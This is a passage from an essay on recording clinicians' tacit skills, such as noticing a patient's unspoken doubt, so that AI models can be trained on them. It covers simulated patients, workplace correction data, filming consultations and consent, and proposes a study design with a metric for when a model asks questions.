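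Corrections like these could improve the simulated users that developers rely on for multi-turn rewards. These simulated users tend to answer every question frankly. If a simulated patient who drives a bus immediately said that he couldn't reach a toilet for three hours, a doctor would probably object that a real patient would say "fine" first. The developer could then train a model on conversations with simulated patients who hide their doubts.

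The principles often left out when they applied. In the early trial, 20% of 276 replies broke a principle or sounded wrong in the conversation. For example, the patient sometimes reacted hesitantly to encouragement that nobody had offered. Louie and colleagues therefore had the model turn each principle into yes-or-no questions and check whether it applied before using it. They tested this on 40 replies of the kind that had gone wrong. Counsellors judged that the version with these checks followed the principles better in 35% of cases and worse in 5%, with the rest tied. But one counsellor thought that a reply ranked only third for following the principles "feels like the most realistic response", so the list still left out some of what the counsellors knew.

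Some principles also contradicted each other. Counsellors told 12 patients to ask actively for solutions and 3 not to seek any. Either behaviour is believable in a particular person, but combining both in one rulebook would produce an unrealistic patient. On a seven-point scale, the counsellors rated their own patients 0.80 points more authentic with the principles than without. Five counsellors who judged the conversations without knowing which version they were reading rated them only 0.31 points more authentic. Everything took place in text, so the counsellors could not give feedback on how a patient looked.

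Companies that use AI assistants are already collecting corrections as a by-product of work. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-support worker who replaces an assistant's reply with an approved exception for a customer in hardship. The company stores both versions. It can use the new one as an example for the assistant to look up, and the pair as preference data for training the assistant's successor. The pair shows what the worker changed but may not show how she knew that this customer qualified, so the successor could learn to grant exceptions too freely. A text box labelled "What made you change this?" would help, as long as she fills it in while she still remembers.

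Corrections also depend on someone noticing the fault. A question the assistant should have asked is harder to notice than a false statement, because it never appears on the screen. Zheng and colleagues found that users overlooked even obvious mistakes when the assistant had made them feel understood.

### Recording real work and its results

A recording can preserve habits that nobody noticed at the time. The fullest attempt to record ordinary medical practice is *Observer* (Johnson, Alasaly and colleagues, 2025), a collection of primary care visits in Philadelphia. One camera films the whole room, and the patient and clinician can each wear another on their forehead. The researchers also keep a transcript, the clinician's notes, surveys of both patient and clinician, and a log of everything the clinician did in the electronic medical record from 24 hours before the visit to 48 hours after.

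These sources would recover much of the bus driver's visit. The doctor's camera would show the driver's face, the audio would contain the two-second pause before "fine", and the log might show that the doctor began one prescription and sent another. A model trained on all of them together could learn that the change of drug followed the pause, but not what the doctor had seen in the driver's face if the people preparing the data had blurred it.

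Johnson and colleagues blur faces and alter voices before sharing recordings, which protects patients but can remove a facial expression that made the doctor stop. In a test on the first 11 hours, their software de-identified 91% of the video, so people still had to check the results. Welink and colleagues protected patients at the recording stage by filming only the doctor and recording the patient's voice. A developer who wants facial cues would need patients' specific permission to keep their faces visible, and probably a secure place to train the model without releasing the video. Alternatively, someone could label each expression and its timing before the blurring, although the labeller would then decide which expressions matter.

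Workplace software records activity on a much larger scale. Ekelhart and colleagues cite a programme at Meta that recorded employees' screens and keystrokes to train agents to do similar tasks. Such logs preserve the order of steps, the corrections and the pauses, but a long pause may mean that the employee was thinking, asking a colleague or taking a break.

Results can help show which habits are worth learning, but only if the developer picks the right results to measure. In the Alibaba experiment, *Generative AI in Action*, customers rated the service higher when agents had AI assistance, but they came back with the same problem about as often. Agents with the assistant replied faster and wrote more of the messages, while customers contributed less. A model rewarded for ratings would learn to do more of this. For a consultation, a better measure than satisfaction would be whether the patient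 is still following the agreed plan three months later.

### Consent and behaviour on camera

Johnson and colleagues approached 210 patients to get their first 100 recorded visits. Of these patients, 129 agreed, but 29 were not recorded because of illness, rescheduling or practical problems. In a study of emergency departments by Manojlovich and colleagues, 54 of 69 patients agreed to be filmed. The researchers did not approach critically ill patients or, generally, anyone the physician thought unsuitable, such as people with mental health complaints. The recordings therefore probably include too few of the conversations in which a doctor most needs to check in.

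Clinicians can be reluctant too. Johnson and colleagues planned to have them comment while watching recordings of their own visits, but the clinicians disliked seeing themselves on video. The researchers surveyed them instead, so the collection has excellent recordings but no cued recall. Van Braak and colleagues found that participants in cued-recall interviews could feel judged. They recommend an interviewer who has no part in the participant's training, and report that people open up more to a peer, especially a less experienced one.

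Watching a recording can also affect patients. *Video recording as a data collection method in vulnerable populations* describes people who, after leaving intensive care, watched recordings of themselves struggling to communicate with staff and came to remember their illness differently. It advises showing patients such recordings only when this serves the study's main aim and nothing else would provide the same insight.

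Being on camera seems to change behaviour less than one might expect, though the evidence is limited. Clinicians in Johnson and colleagues' study reported an effect in 5 of the first 100 visits. One of these effects was an improvement, in which the clinician reminded a student to have patients take their shirts off before examining them. Manojlovich and colleagues cite an earlier study of cancer specialists in which doctors and patients reacted visibly to the camera only 0.1% of the time, mostly near the start. But that study counted only behaviour directed at the camera, so it would have missed a doctor who asked one more question than usual because someone might watch the video. She might not have realised it herself. Such changes would matter a good deal to a researcher measuring how often doctors check in, but less to a developer who wants good examples of checking in.

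Employees are less able than patients to refuse. Ekelhart and colleagues point out that a worker who leaves a company loses access to the prompts, examples and corrections she built up there, while the company keeps using them. They also cite research suggesting that people withhold knowledge when they expect an employer to use it against them. But a worker whose job centers on an AI assistant may be unable to withhold much without giving up the assistant.

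A company can delete a prompt or stored example that a professional contributed, provided it recorded who wrote it and kept track of the copies. Once a model has been trained on that contribution, the only reliable way to remove it is to retrain the model without it. Ekelhart and colleagues therefore want companies to record the contributor, purpose and confidentiality of each item when they first store it. Patients who consent to being recorded should also be told about this limit, because a promise that they can withdraw at any time is hard to keep after training.

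### A design for one norm: checking in

Suppose a developer wants a model to learn when to check in with patients. The norm could be that before acting on a plan, a doctor should find out whether the patient has an unspoken doubt about it. The developer would be sensible to begin with visits in which the doctor proposes a new drug, because these have a clear sequence of proposal, reply and prescription.

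**What to record.** The doctor wears a camera that records the patient's face. The transcript includes the length of every silence, and the computer log shows when the doctor starts, stops or changes a prescription. Researchers keep every proposal, including those after which the doctor carried on, because a model also has to learn when not to ask. If the finished model will only receive text, they should also collect typed consultations, in which doctors cannot see the patient's face. At Johnson and colleagues' rate, researchers would have to approach about 630 patients to record 300 visits.

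Researchers should ask the patient first, because only the patient knows whether there was a doubt. In *Medical students’ experiences when empathizing with patients’ emotional issues*, actors playing patients watched the video straight after the consultation and stopped it wherever they had shown an emotional cue. The students then watched about 30 seconds on either side. Real patients could stop the video wherever they had a doubt they did not mention. In *Investigating the meaning of ‘good’ or ‘very good’ patient evaluations of care*, patients rewatched their own GP consultations and explained the ratings they had given, so the method should be practicable. A patient who told the doctor "fine" may tell a researcher the same, so researchers should also telephone three months later to ask whether he is taking the tablets.

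The doctor watches the same moments separately from the patient. *Stratified primary care versus non-stratified care for musculoskeletal pain* includes ten matched pairs of such interviews with GPs and patients. Within a day or two, the interviewer asks what the doctor notices and accepts "I don't know" as an answer. Finally, five doctors who were not there watch each clip up to the end of the patient's reply. They say independently whether they would continue, wait or ask, and the researchers store all five answers.

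The record of the bus driver's visit might then state that he said "fine" after two seconds, with his eyes lowered, and that the doctor stopped typing and asked him about it. It might add that he confirmed he was thinking of his route, and that three of five doctors would have asked. It might end by noting that the drug was changed and that he was still taking the new one at three months. A developer could use this as a demonstration. If the doctor had missed his doubt, the developer could replace what she said with a question from the panel. For preference data, the developer could pair two answers that differ only in whether the same question comes before or after the prescription.

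**How to score timing.** A question counts only if it comes after the patient's reply and before the doctor, or the model, acts on the plan. Suppose the test contains 200 proposals, and 40 of the patients had a doubt:

| Model | Doubtful patients asked in time | Other patients asked | Difference between the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks after every proposal | 40 of 40 | 160 of 160 | 0 |
| Asks at random, 20% of the time | 8 of 40 | 32 of 160 | 0 |
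| Responds to cues | 30 of 40 (75%) | 20 of 160 (12.5%) | 62.5 points |

The last column measures timing alone, so the first two models both score zero. The developer should still report the other columns, because asking everybody would be better for some drugs.

To test whether the model has learned the cue, the developer should use visits from clinics and doctors that contributed no training data. Otherwise, the model might score well by recognising one doctor's habits. The developer should add pairs of staged clips in which an actor says the same words, once immediately and once after looking away for two seconds. If the model has learned the cue, its output will include a question about how the patient feels more often for the clips with the delay. The developer should also compare it with a cheaper alternative, the same model without the new data but with the instruction "After proposing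 a new drug, ask how the patient feels about it."

If the trained model finds nearly as many doubts with far fewer questions, the next step is a randomised trial with real patients and a supervising doctor. The main outcome should be whether, three months later, each patient is either following the plan they agreed to or has changed it with their doctor. If the one-sentence instruction does just as well, the developer can use that and skip the filming.
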